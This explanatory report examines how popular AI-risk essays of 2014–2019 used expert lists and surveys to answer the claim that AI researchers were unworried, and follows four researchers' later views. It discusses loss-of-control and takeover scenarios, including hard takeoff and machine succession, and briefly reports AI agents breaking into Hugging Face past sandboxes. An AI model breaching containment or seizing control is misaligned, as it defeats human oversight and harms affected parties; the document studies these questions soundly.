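# Appeals to expert opinion in popular AI risk essays, 2014–2019

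## The objection that real AI researchers were not worried, and the essays that answered it

Between 2014 and 2019, writers warned general readers in a series of popular essays that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might endanger humanity. They focused on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. They feared it could cause an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In this report, an explainer is a long essay, FAQ, article or video that introduces this risk to general readers.

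Popular writers on AI risk faced the objection that researchers who built AI systems did not seem alarmed, so no one else should be. They responded by naming AI researchers who had voiced concern and by citing surveys of AI researchers, chiefly one that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom conducted in 2012–13 and one that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in 2016. The people who raised the objection did not all mean the same thing by it, and whether this evidence answers them depends on what they meant.

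### The objection in 2015

The celebrities who made the danger famous did not work on AI. In late 2014 the cosmologist Stephen Hawking suggested that advanced AI could end the human race. Soon afterwards, TechRadar's *Scared of robots* reported, a Reddit user asked Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates how great a threat superintelligence posed. Gates said he was concerned and did not understand why some people were not. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, had gone further. The Week's *Bill Gates* quoted him calling for regulatory oversight and saying that with AI "we're summoning the demon".

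Popular Science replied to Gates's remark within days, in *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). The writer questioned four people: Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix, who founded the AI startup Vicarious; Yann LeCun, director of AI research at Facebook; and Yoshua Bengio, who led a machine learning laboratory in Montreal. They were chosen for their experience in machine learning (software that learns from data) and deep learning (a branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks), not for their published opinions. The writer concluded that "genuine" AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence creeping up on them, now or later.

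Some of the irritation was with the press. That January the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter on building safety measures into AI. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* praised the letter as even-handed and accused BBC News of reporting something false about it.

The most durable line came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. The news site Fusion, later Splinter, profiled him in *The case against killer robots*, which Robohub had linked to by 27 February 2015. Ng said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said Mars might be crowded and polluted in hundreds of years, with people dying, but nobody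 could do anything productive about it in 2015. He allowed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. His remark makes two claims, that the danger is remote and that work on it now would achieve nothing, and a reply to one does not answer the other.

In May the technologist and author Ramez Naam stated the objection plainly in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, a guest post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that Hawking, Musk and Gates were not AI researchers and, as far as he knew, had not worked substantially with AI. He then quoted four people who had: LeCun, Ng, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Michael Littman of Brown University. Littman had already dismissed enslavement or destruction by superintelligent machines as "purely science fiction" in a Live Science article, which Polhemus (2015) summarised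 for the university in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*.

Together, the three articles relied on seven people for their whole case. Naam's post and the Fusion profile use the same quotation from Ng, and LeCun appears in both Naam's post and Popular Science. The seven were well placed, but nobody had sampled opinion across the field.

### Three things the objection could mean

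Popular Science alone printed three versions of the claim, and each would need different evidence.

1. *No serious researcher worries.* This is the natural reading of the line about "genuine" researchers.
2. *Most researchers do not worry.* The magazine's print article of March 2015, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, claimed only that few people who worked in AI were particularly worried.
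3. *The researchers who know most do not worry.* The online article closed by asking why anyone should heed Gates when those most familiar with AI research gave superintelligence a low priority.

A single counterexample defeats the claim that no serious researcher worries, so a short list of names is enough if each person is both a serious researcher and worried. The essays usually named Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was another candidate. Even the Fusion profile noted that he had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google. A critic can rescue the claim by refusing to call anyone who worries a "genuine" researcher, but that makes the claim true by definition and uninformative about AI.

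A list of ten eminent researchers who are worried, or seven who are sceptical, can't show what most researchers think, because either list could exist even if 95% of the field disagreed with the people on it. A claim about most researchers needs a survey with a defined population, a fair sample, a question about worry itself, and a high enough response rate.

The claim about those who know most is harder still to assess, because it depends on what counts as knowing. Popular Science counted experience with deep learning. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk, doubted that this was the right skill. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (December 2014), he pointed out that AI scientists are experts at building practical systems, not at long-term forecasting, where he called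 their record mixed at best. But explainer authors were willing to claim the same authority when it suited them. Tim Urban, on his blog Wait But Why (2015), described the respondents to the Müller–Bostrom survey as "the people who know the most about this".

In the comments on *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, one reader compared AI researchers who expect superintelligence with astrophysicists who expect microbes on Mars, arguing that people who are optimistic about something are the most likely to enter the field that studies it. Alexander answered that rejecting the researchers as biased and outsiders as ignorant would leave nobody to trust. Another reader replied that both groups might well be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That seems logically right, but it weakens the 2015 objection at least as much as it weakens the explainers, since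 the objection asks readers to defer to AI researchers.

### Four questions that "worried" runs together

An expert who says "I am not worried" might be answering any of four questions: whether human-level AI is possible, when it will come, how bad the results could be, and whether anyone should work on the risk now. A person can give a reassuring answer to one question and an alarming answer to another without contradicting themselves.

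LeCun and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, both regulars in the reassuring articles, thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely but still worth working to prevent. In the Popular Science print article, LeCun stressed that human-level AI is a difficult, perhaps hopeless, goal. In a fuller statement that Alexander quoted on Slate Star Codex, he said that an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, but that people should still think about it, design precautions and set up ethics panels. Horvitz told one interviewer that he fundamentally did not think humans would lose control of AI. He told another, from the American broadcaster NPR, that even a small chance of such scenarios made it worth investing time and effort.

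Etzioni argued that the popular dystopia equates intelligence with autonomy by assuming that a smart computer will form its own goals and have its own will. Muehlhauser's World Economic Forum piece had rejected that scenario five months before Naam quoted Etzioni. In Muehlhauser's version, the machine uses all available resources to pursue some goal, such as winning an election, and destroys humanity as a side effect, without ever becoming conscious or malicious. Etzioni's point counts against the films, but to answer Muehlhauser he would have needed to show that a capable system would stay harmless while pursuing a goal that people had given it.

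Alexander thought the disagreement was about the last of the four questions. He wrote that sceptics and believers differed over when to start preparing, not over when human-level AI would arrive, and pointed out that Muehlhauser and Bostrom both expected it later than the surveyed scientists did. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* explained Ng's position differently. The essay said he did care about safety but put near-term problems first because he expected human-level AI later than others did.

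On Ng, the institute has the stronger argument. Muehlhauser wanted work to begin early because he thought safety would take several decades of research. If that research takes 50 years and human-level AI is 300 years away, the work can wait 250 years, but if human-level AI is 40 years away, it is already late to start. The date therefore matters a great deal to someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away. It matters much less to people who disagree over whether it will arrive in 2040 or 2070, and Alexander seems to have had them in mind.

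### The explainers

Urban published the first of the two parts of *The AI Revolution* on 22 January 2015, soon after the warnings from Hawking and Musk, and the second the same month. In part two, he grouped well-known thinkers by how soon they expected superintelligence. His appeal to expert opinion rested on surveys, and he used Müller and Bostrom's numbers to show what the combined opinions looked like.

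Alexander's May 2015 post quoted and replied directly to Popular Science, Fusion and Naam. He accused Naam of quoting the same few cherry-picked researchers as everyone else, and answered with his own list of professors and industry scientists. He also cited the survey, but warned that people who took human-level AI seriously might have been more likely to respond. He worried that his list would suggest a field split into hostile sides. He thought both sides wanted a few bright people to start preliminary work and nobody to panic or ban research.

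Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) was for newcomers. One early answer names Shane Legg of DeepMind, Hawking, Gates, Musk and Russell, then gives the survey a single sentence. It groups the three outsiders with two researchers without acknowledging the objection to citing outsiders. The FAQ also responds to Ng, whom it wrongly places at Facebook, and his comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars. It concedes that if AI climbed slowly past human level, over decades or centuries, planning now would be as silly as Ng said, but argues that growth can be deceptive. In its example, Mars can hold 10 billion people, a colony of 100 doubles every twenty years, and the colonists agree to worry once the planet is 75% full. Alexander calculated that they would reach that point after 458 years and have six years left. On his own assumptions the correct figures are about 523 years and eight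 years, but the error doesn't affect his point. The example answers Ng's claim that the problem is remote, but not his claim that there was no productive work to do.

The Future of Life Institute's myths page is undated, though its reading list includes talks from a 2017 conference. It calls it a misconception that only "luddites" (opponents of technology) who know little about AI worry about it, and recalls that an audience of AI researchers laughed when Russell mentioned the idea. Russell and the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, had rebutted a similar charge in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). The page is more careful about timing than most explainers. It cites a poll at the institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where the median guess was 2045, but concludes that the leading experts disagree and nobody knows. It also argues that a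 non-negligible risk is enough to justify a modest research budget, just as a homeowner buys insurance without believing that a fire is likely. The institute's longer page, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, relies more on names, citing Hawking, Musk and Gates, "joined by many leading AI researchers".

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, made a looser appeal to expert opinion. In *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), which announced the first version of its profile of the problem, it wrote that "many experts" saw a significant chance of superintelligence this century. In the later version, *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, Wiblin (2017) wrote that "a growing number of experts", ranging from Hawking to Russell, expected machines far more intelligent than people. Neither phrase indicates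 what share of experts held the view, and both concern whether and when such machines will come, not how many experts were worried about them.

*The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (Piper, 2018), the last of the main explainers, took a general audience through nine questions on the news site Vox. It opened with Hawking and Musk, then added prominent figures at Oxford and Berkeley and many working AI researchers. Kelsey Piper also quoted researchers directly, including Russell and Rosie Campbell, according to a 21 December announcement by CHAI (2018), the Berkeley centre that Russell leads.

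### Reading a survey figure

The surveys covered high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), their term for roughly human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that could do most people's jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them. The 2016 survey used a different definition, so the two surveys' dates are not directly comparable.

Many of the figures that explainers quoted are medians or means of individual respondents' answers. Suppose five researchers put the probability that advanced AI leads to existential catastrophe at 0%, 5%, 5%, 35% and 45%. The median, the middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 18%. None of them thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, so it would be false to say that 18% of researchers expect one. The Epoch Times made this kind of claim about the Müller–Bostrom survey in May 2015, and DaveS7 passed it on to Slashdot readers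 in *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI*. Extreme answers also tend to change the mean more than the median. If the most pessimistic researcher had said 95% instead of 45%, the mean would rise to 28% and the median would stay at 5%. A median therefore suits questions about dates, where a few people give answers centuries away.

If the surveyors had invited ten researchers and only these five had replied, the response rate would be 50%. If the other five would all have said 0%, the true mean for the ten would be 9% and the true median 0%. This error is called non-response bias, and it occurs when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. Real response rates were often lower than 50%. In the 2016 survey, 352 of 1,634 invited researchers responded, or about 22%, by the count Alexander gave on Slate Star Codex the following year.

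A pooled figure is a single number calculated from the answers of several groups of respondents, so it depends on how many people each group contributed. The dates that Urban quoted from Müller and Bostrom, for example, were pooled from four groups. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording of a question rather than its subject.

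## Lists of AI researchers who had voiced concern

Scott Alexander published the most detailed of the lists on Slate Star Codex in May 2015, as a "counter-list" to Naam's four sceptics. It disproves the claim that no serious AI researcher worries about superintelligence. It does not establish how many do, and several people on it had expressed something other than worry.

### Twelve names

Alexander set three conditions. Candidates had to be prestigious, either as full professors at good universities who had highly cited papers or as respected scientists at big companies. They had to work in AI and machine learning. They also had to have publicly and firmly expressed views, more than once, about an approaching singularity, an extreme danger from superintelligence, or both. The singularity is the hypothetical point at which machines start designing better machines and surpass human abilities.

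The "and/or" makes the criteria broad. A researcher who expected machines to overtake humanity soon and looked forward to it met the third condition, as did one who feared extinction. The table sorts Alexander's twelve names by what his quotations show.

| Researcher | Position in 2015 | What Alexander quoted | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Professor, Berkeley | Capable systems with the wrong values could cause "species-ending problems" | Concern about catastrophe |
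| David McAllester | Professor, Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | Self-improving machines would pose an "incredibly dangerous scenario" | Concern about catastrophe |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder, DeepMind | Careful preparation for superintelligence might "avert disaster" | Concern about catastrophe |
| Steve Omohundro | Head of the think-tank Self-Aware Systems | Advanced AI systems will probably share basic drives, which designers must understand | Concern about catastrophe |
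| Murray Shanahan | Professor, Imperial College London | A book description calling the singularity both an existential threat and an opportunity | Concern about catastrophe |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Professor, Lugano | An intelligence explosion within decades if trends continue; Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" | Belief in rapid progress, some concern |
| Andrew Davison | Professor, Imperial College London | Superhuman AI perhaps within 20–30 years | Belief in rapid progress |
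| Marcus Hutter | Professor, Australian National University | A possible "technological explosion" this century | Belief in rapid progress |
| I. J. Good | Died 2009 | The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make | Belief in rapid progress |
| Alan Turing | Died 1954 | People should at some stage expect "the machines to take control" | Loss of control, without a verdict |
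| Hans Moravec | Former professor, Carnegie Mellon | A book description calling robots humanity's "evolutionary heirs" | Acceptance of machine successors |
| Richard Sutton | Professor, Alberta | AIs "will not be under our control" and ordinary humans will matter less | Acceptance of machine successors, some concern |

Russell is the strongest entry on these lists. He argued on his website that AI would probably succeed, that unconstrained success would bring huge risks and huge benefits, and that people should therefore ask now how to improve the odds. He answered those who thought any danger was centuries away with an example from physics. Ernest Rutherford confidently declared that nobody would ever extract usable energy from atoms, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction.

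McAllester was less worried than the phrase in the table suggests. He wrote on his blog that nobody could really predict when human-level AI would arrive, and quoted John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, who used to say it was "between five and five hundred years" away. He thought it prudent to study how to make AI friendly, but he expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to serve as a test bed, leaving time to think about the dangerous stages. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would become practically important only after that.

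Schmidhuber proposed a remedy, the "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is good according to its original goals. A designer who chose those goals well could set the machine on the right path, but Schmidhuber added that other people might build Gödel machines with different goals, and the machines would compete. Hutter expected a society of software agents running ever faster, in which the value of an individual life would suddenly drop. It's hard to tell from his passage whether this forecast alarmed him.

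Alexander's entry for Good quotes the sentence about the last invention from Good's 1965 paper but omits its final condition, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. That condition would have justified the entry. Good and Turing show that the idea is old and that first-rate minds took it seriously, but they are not evidence of what AI researchers thought in 2015.

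Alexander applied his other conditions loosely too. For Moravec and Shanahan, he quoted Amazon's descriptions of their books, which publishers write to sell copies, instead of several strong statements by the men themselves. Moravec and Omohundro were former professors, and by Alexander's own account neither worked at a big company. These lapses don't hurt his case much, because Russell and Legg would have been enough to answer Popular Science, but they do make "twelve leading AI researchers are worried about AI risk" a bad summary. By a fair count, the entries of five living researchers express concern about catastrophe, or seven if Schmidhuber and Sutton are included.

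### What a list can prove

Alexander thanked people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute for help and suggestions. They were well placed to know which researchers had voiced concern. He also invited readers to dispute his choices or name anyone important he had forgotten, and later noted two more candidates, Fredkin and Minsky. This was a sensible way to find worried researchers but a poor way to find out how common they were, since nobody was counting those who weren't worried.

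The length of such a list is weak evidence of how common a view is. Suppose the field had 500 researchers as eminent as the ones Alexander was looking for. His ten living names would be 2% of them, and Naam's four sceptics would be 0.8%. If nobody belonged to both groups, the share who held one of the views Alexander was collecting could be anything from 2% to 99.2%.

If Alexander had drawn ten of the 500 at random and found that all ten shared his concern, he could have been fairly confident that more than 74% of the 500 did, because a true share of 74% would produce that result only about one time in twenty. Ten names can be strong or weak evidence about the whole group, depending on how he chose them and how many people he looked at who did not qualify.

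Three of the people he quoted offered hints about the rest of the field. McAllester wrote that most computer science academics dismissed any talk of real success in AI. Davison introduced his views as possibly "going out on a limb" in proper scientific circles. Both remarks suggest that the people on the list were in a minority. Russell, however, reported that senior researchers who had never expressed concern in public were privately starting to take the issue seriously. If so, any list of public statements would miss some concerned researchers. These are impressions from three people with different acquaintances, and they don't establish whether dismissal or private concern was more common.

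Naam's list on Marginal Revolution does worse on the same test. He gave no criteria, and his quotations are less relevant. Littman called it unrealistic to think computers would suddenly wake up and turn on people, though he wanted researchers to take nearer dangers seriously, such as trading algorithms crashing the economy. LeCun observed that most people who asked whether an AI might remove its own safeguards were not AI researchers, which is a remark about the questioners. Ng said that most of the people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to sentience or consciousness. This at least reports what several researchers believed, but they were Ng's acquaintances, and a machine could be dangerous without being conscious.

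Two days after Alexander's post, Krakovna (2015) summarised it on the Future of Life Institute's website in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*. She reproduced his criteria in full but called the post "a comprehensive review of the opinions of prominent AI researchers". This was much more than Alexander had claimed, since a comprehensive review would have had to cover prominent researchers whatever they thought.

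### Did the sceptics and the worried agree?

The second half of Alexander's post argues that there was little controversy between sceptics and the AI risk movement, whatever their numbers. He noticed that sceptics kept making two points: that nobody was close to human-level AI or could see an obvious path to it, and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He accepted both, and said the movement's leaders did too. He also thought both camps were happy for a few bright people to begin preliminary work.

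Alexander's main examples were LeCun and Horvitz. LeCun had compared the ethics panels he wanted for AI to the bioethics panels that scientists set up in the 1970s and 1980s, before genetic engineering was widespread. An NPR reporter who interviewed Horvitz wrote that he thought expecting a virtual receptionist to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. Yet Horvitz admitted to "mixed feelings" about the singularity and favoured some investment in precautions. Alexander asked, "With enemies like these, who needs friends?", suggesting that these apparent opponents in fact supported the case for concern.

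This is a good reply to anyone who cites LeCun or Horvitz as proof that the subject deserves no attention, but it understates the dispute. Alexander partly took it back near the end, where he conceded that there were "very serious differences of opinion in how quickly we need to act". He thought these were mostly about whether people could deal with the problem when they came to it or whether there would be a "hard takeoff", in which AI advances so fast that events get out of control before anyone can respond.

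That concession covers most of what was in dispute. If AI takes twenty years to go from human level to far beyond it, LeCun's panels can watch and correct mistakes along the way, but if it takes a week, a working method of control has to exist beforehand. People who disagree about the speed can sincerely agree that a few researchers should start now and still disagree about whether a few are enough. LeCun's statement ended by citing Bengio for the view that "we have quite a bit of time".

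Alexander also complained that he saw less evidence than he would like that most AI researchers with opinions understood the possibility of a hard takeoff, or any of the technical work on safety. He may have been right, but the complaint weakens the list above it, which persuades only readers who give weight to what AI researchers think. If most researchers have not understood the question, their opinions are weak evidence, even the alarming ones. Krakovna left the disagreement about urgency out of her summary and concluded that AI researchers agreed that "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

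### The open letter of January 2015

One commenter on Alexander's post objected that Hawking and Musk had joined a very public movement about AI risk while actual AI researchers had not. Dozens of AI researchers had signed a public letter four months earlier, but it is less clear whether signing it amounted to joining such a movement.

According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, the letter followed a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015, which Musk attended. The institute announced the letter on 11 January in Galef's notice *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, reports that over 70 AI scientists and AI safety researchers had signed by then.

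The full text of the letter is on the Future of Life Institute's website as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories recommended more research to ensure that AI systems are "robust and beneficial", and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They called this research important and timely, and said there were concrete directions that people could pursue immediately. The words "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the letter. Its closest reference to a danger is the phrase "potential pitfalls", which also appears in the summary of the accompanying document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015).

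A researcher could sign that text because she feared the end of humanity, or because she wanted self-driving cars to brake reliably. The names suggest that people signed for very different reasons:

- All four of the people whom Popular Science had interviewed for its reassuring article signed: George, Phoenix, LeCun and Bengio.
- Two of Naam's four sceptics, LeCun and Etzioni, signed, and so did Horvitz.
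- Five of Alexander's ten living researchers appear among the prominent signatories: Russell, Legg, Omohundro, Shanahan and Davison.
- Müller, Bostrom and Grace, who ran the surveys that the explainers cited, signed too.

So a signature is not evidence of whether a researcher was worried or sceptical. *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), the version AI Magazine printed that December, even lists George and Phoenix among its ten authors. Those ten are the first ten prominent signatories, in the same order, so the credit may be little evidence of who drafted the text.

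Journalists overstated what the letter said. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* reported that more than 1,000 people had signed a letter about AI "developing beyond human control", a subject the letter never raises. The count on the institute's page has since passed 11,000. That total includes philosophers, investors and a co-founder of Apple, so it would be wrong to quote it as the number of AI researchers who signed.

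The letter is good evidence, though, that many of the field's leading figures, including several sceptics, thought useful work on making AI do what people want could start straight away. Ng had claimed that there was nothing productive to do about evil AI in 2015. The signatories did not say that this work would control a superintelligence, so a defender of Ng could argue that they were talking about a different problem. But Ng could no longer present work on AI safety in general as something that only outsiders wanted.

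### Where four of them stand now

Lists of names also go out of date. Legg, Bengio, LeCun and Sutton all spoke about the danger in 2025 or 2026, and two of them no longer belong in the groups the 2015 articles put them in.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, best fits the description of an AI researcher who has voiced concern. In September 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI capabilities must not outpace safety controls, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had just called for slower releases of the most advanced models, and Legg thought the proposal "worth considering". He still gave a 50% chance of a "minimal" form of artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the cognitive abilities of a human brain, by 2028.

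Bengio has changed his position on AI risk. In October 2026 he published an essay addressed to employees of leading AI companies, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (Bengio 2026). He wrote that he had long played down his colleagues' arguments, telling himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. He blamed motivated reasoning, saying he had believed what let him continue work he loved. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 convinced him that the field was much further along than he had assumed, and he now wants it to slow down. A few weeks before the essay, he told the news agency AFP that the destruction of humanity was one extreme possibility, according to The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*.

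His account matters for the 2015 objection because Popular Science had presented him as someone who knew better than Gates. If he remembers correctly, he was calm because he was guessing about timing and did not want to think ill of his own work, and his technical expertise did not prevent either. One man's recollection cannot show that other sceptics reasoned the same way, but it counts against the assumption that those closest to the work must judge its dangers best.

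LeCun's views have not moved closer to those of Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with him. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he told Forlini (2026) that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test their systems.

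On 12 October 2026, LeCun explained his reasons in Seoul. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news site report, quotes him as saying that AI develops gradually in many areas, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. He thought that AI development with proper safety standards would be safer than building jet aircraft, and he opposed slowing it down. In 2015 he had wanted precautions against an unlikely and distant danger, and he still wants safety standards. He and Bengio could agree on a little preliminary research, but the difference over hard takeoff that Alexander mentioned at the end of his post now divides them on whether to slow the industry.

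Sutton is the most awkward case, because Alexander had listed him among the researchers taking the risk seriously. Soon after Sutton won the Turing Award in March 2025, BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"* (2025) reported his criticism of people who predict disaster. That September he told a conference that fear of AI was exaggerated and that certain organisations and people stoked it for their own benefit, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

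His forecast has barely changed, however. Speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the same month, he argued that it is inevitable that digital intelligences or augmented humans will succeed humanity as it now is. His argument had four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
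4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton said the outcome could be good or bad, and thought people should try to make it good and keep any change voluntary. But he encouraged them to think positively about succession and to consider treating the machines as offspring to be proud of. In 2015 Alexander had quoted him predicting that AIs would escape human control and that "conventional humans will be less important". The quotation did not itself express alarm, though readers could take it as a warning. Sutton did say then that society needed legal and political mechanisms to make things work out well, so he was not indifferent to the dangers. He is still building the technology. In July 2026 he founded Oak Lab, a research company that hopes to create an AI agent that runs on 20 watts (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research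 lab*).

### Alexander's experiment on his readers

The lists were meant to persuade, and in 2016 Alexander tried to measure whether essays on AI risk changed anyone's mind. He invited all his readers to take part in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* and told them they could stop reading whenever they lost interest. He published the outcome in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*.

More than 3,000 people took part, and each read an essay assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Those with 0 or 1 read Urban's *The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence*, those with 2 or 3 a draft of Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*, those with 4 or 5 an essay by Lyle Cantor, and those with 6 or 7 one by Michael Cohen. The remaining fifth read a placebo, the physicist Sean Carroll's essay on whether people live in a computer simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only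 about 10% of participants were fairly sure who had written their essay. About 70% said they finished reading.

Alexander chose his main measure before collecting any answers: participants' overall concern about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10. About half the participants rated their concern both before and after reading. Concern rose by 0.5 points on average. He found no significant difference between the four AI essays, but they did significantly better than the placebo. A month later, average concern had fallen by about 0.2 points, and Alexander estimated that about two thirds of the effect remained.

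When Alexander asked participants to rate separate steps in the argument, they gave their lowest ratings to the idea that human-level AI would become superintelligent within a year. The rating was 4.8 before they read an essay meant to convince them and 5.2 afterwards. Alexander thought such a fast takeoff was the point on which sceptics and believers really differed. The idea that superintelligence would follow within 30 years was rated 7.3 both before and after the essay.

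The half-point effect is small, and some of it may not be persuasion. One commenter pointed out that participants could easily tell the AI essays from the placebo, and might have raised their ratings to be polite to a blogger they liked. Alexander replied that some placebo readers seemed puzzled about what their essay had to do with AI risk, which suggests they had not recognised it as a placebo. Another commenter noted that 3,627 people filled in the first questionnaire and only 2,347 the second, so the one-month result leaves out about a third of the participants. The half point is also a before-and-after change, and the gap between the AI essays and the placebo would better measure the essays' effect.

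The participants were also unusually familiar with the debate. About 60% already knew it fairly well, and only about 2% had never heard of it. Concern rose by 0.8 points among those who knew only a little about it, which Alexander didn't consider very different from the overall average. General readers who came across the subject on Vox might have reacted either more or less strongly.

These results do not isolate the effect of appealing to experts, because Alexander did not test the same essay with and without the names and surveys. The test included only the first part of Urban's series, and most of Urban's discussion of the surveys is in the second. Cantor's essay, *Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI*, had two authorities in its title and lost more of its effect over the month than the others did. This does not establish that appeals to authority wear off faster. Alexander attributed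 the drop to noise, Cantor said that his essay was only about a fifth as long as the others, and several readers found it dull.

One of those readers, Rebecca Friedman, told Cantor that his essay felt too much like an argument from authority. She wrote that any field has enough important people in it that, as an outsider, she "couldn't tell if you were cherry-picking". She preferred writers who set out the reasons for worrying, because she found their mistakes easier to spot.

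## The 2012–13 survey by Müller and Bostrom

Popular writers on AI risk relied on surveys as well as lists of names. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), how soon superintelligence would follow, and whether the results would be good or bad for humanity. They published a short version in 2014 and the full paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, in 2016. They reported a median date of around 2040–2050 for an even chance of HLMI, a median date of 2075 for a 90% chance, and a mean probability of about one in three that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad.

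Earlier polls had mostly been smaller. One at a 2009 conference had 21 respondents, and one that Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg ran in 2011 had 35. Müller and Bostrom worded their questions so that readers could compare the answers with those polls. They also published selected results from a poll at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, after obtaining them from the organisers. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Grace (2014) called Müller and Bostrom's survey probably the best then available, two years before she ran her own.

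### The four groups

| Group | Whom Müller and Bostrom invited | Invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI | Participants in two linked 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% |
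| TOP100 | The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| All | | 549 | 170 | 31% |

Müller organised the PT-AI conference in Thessaloniki. Bostrom was an invited speaker and sat on the programme committee, according to the PT-AI website. The participants mostly did theoretical rather than technical work, and many doubted that progress in AI would be easy. Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, gave a keynote. In *Report for “The Reasoner”*, Müller (2011) summarised Dreyfus's warning about a "first step fallacy", in which people succeed at the first step towards AI and assume that the remaining steps lie straight ahead.

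The AGI group came from two conferences in Oxford in December 2012. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Müller and Bostrom worked, hosted both, and the two men organised the one on the impacts and risks of AGI. They announced the survey at the meeting and sent it out about ten days later. Many attendees had already taken a position on the survey's main question. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller (2014) described the AGI community as believing that existing approaches were sufficient in principle to reach human-level general intelligence in the foreseeable future.

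EETN admits only published AI researchers. For TOP100, Müller and Bostrom took the 100 authors with the most citations over all years in Microsoft Academic Search and replaced those who had died. Ranking by lifetime citations favours long careers, and they described this group as senior, older than the average academic and strongly American. They assumed that most people in EETN and TOP100 had never heard of them, and thought this explained those groups' lower response rates.

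The total of 170 is a count of responses rather than people, because Müller and Bostrom sent one questionnaire to anyone who belonged to several groups but counted the answer once for each group. They did not report how many answers they counted more than once. Respondents gave computer science as their main discipline in 107 of the responses and philosophy in 20.

The survey is also not fully independent of the lists of worried researchers. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page of remarks respondents left at the end of the form, includes signed comments from Stuart Russell and Richard Sutton, both on Scott Alexander's list.

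### The invitation and the definition

Müller and Bostrom gave their names in the letter to the TOP100 group and said they would use the results in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. They urged people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", and warned that the questionnaire would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". Of the 100 people in the group, 71 did not reply.

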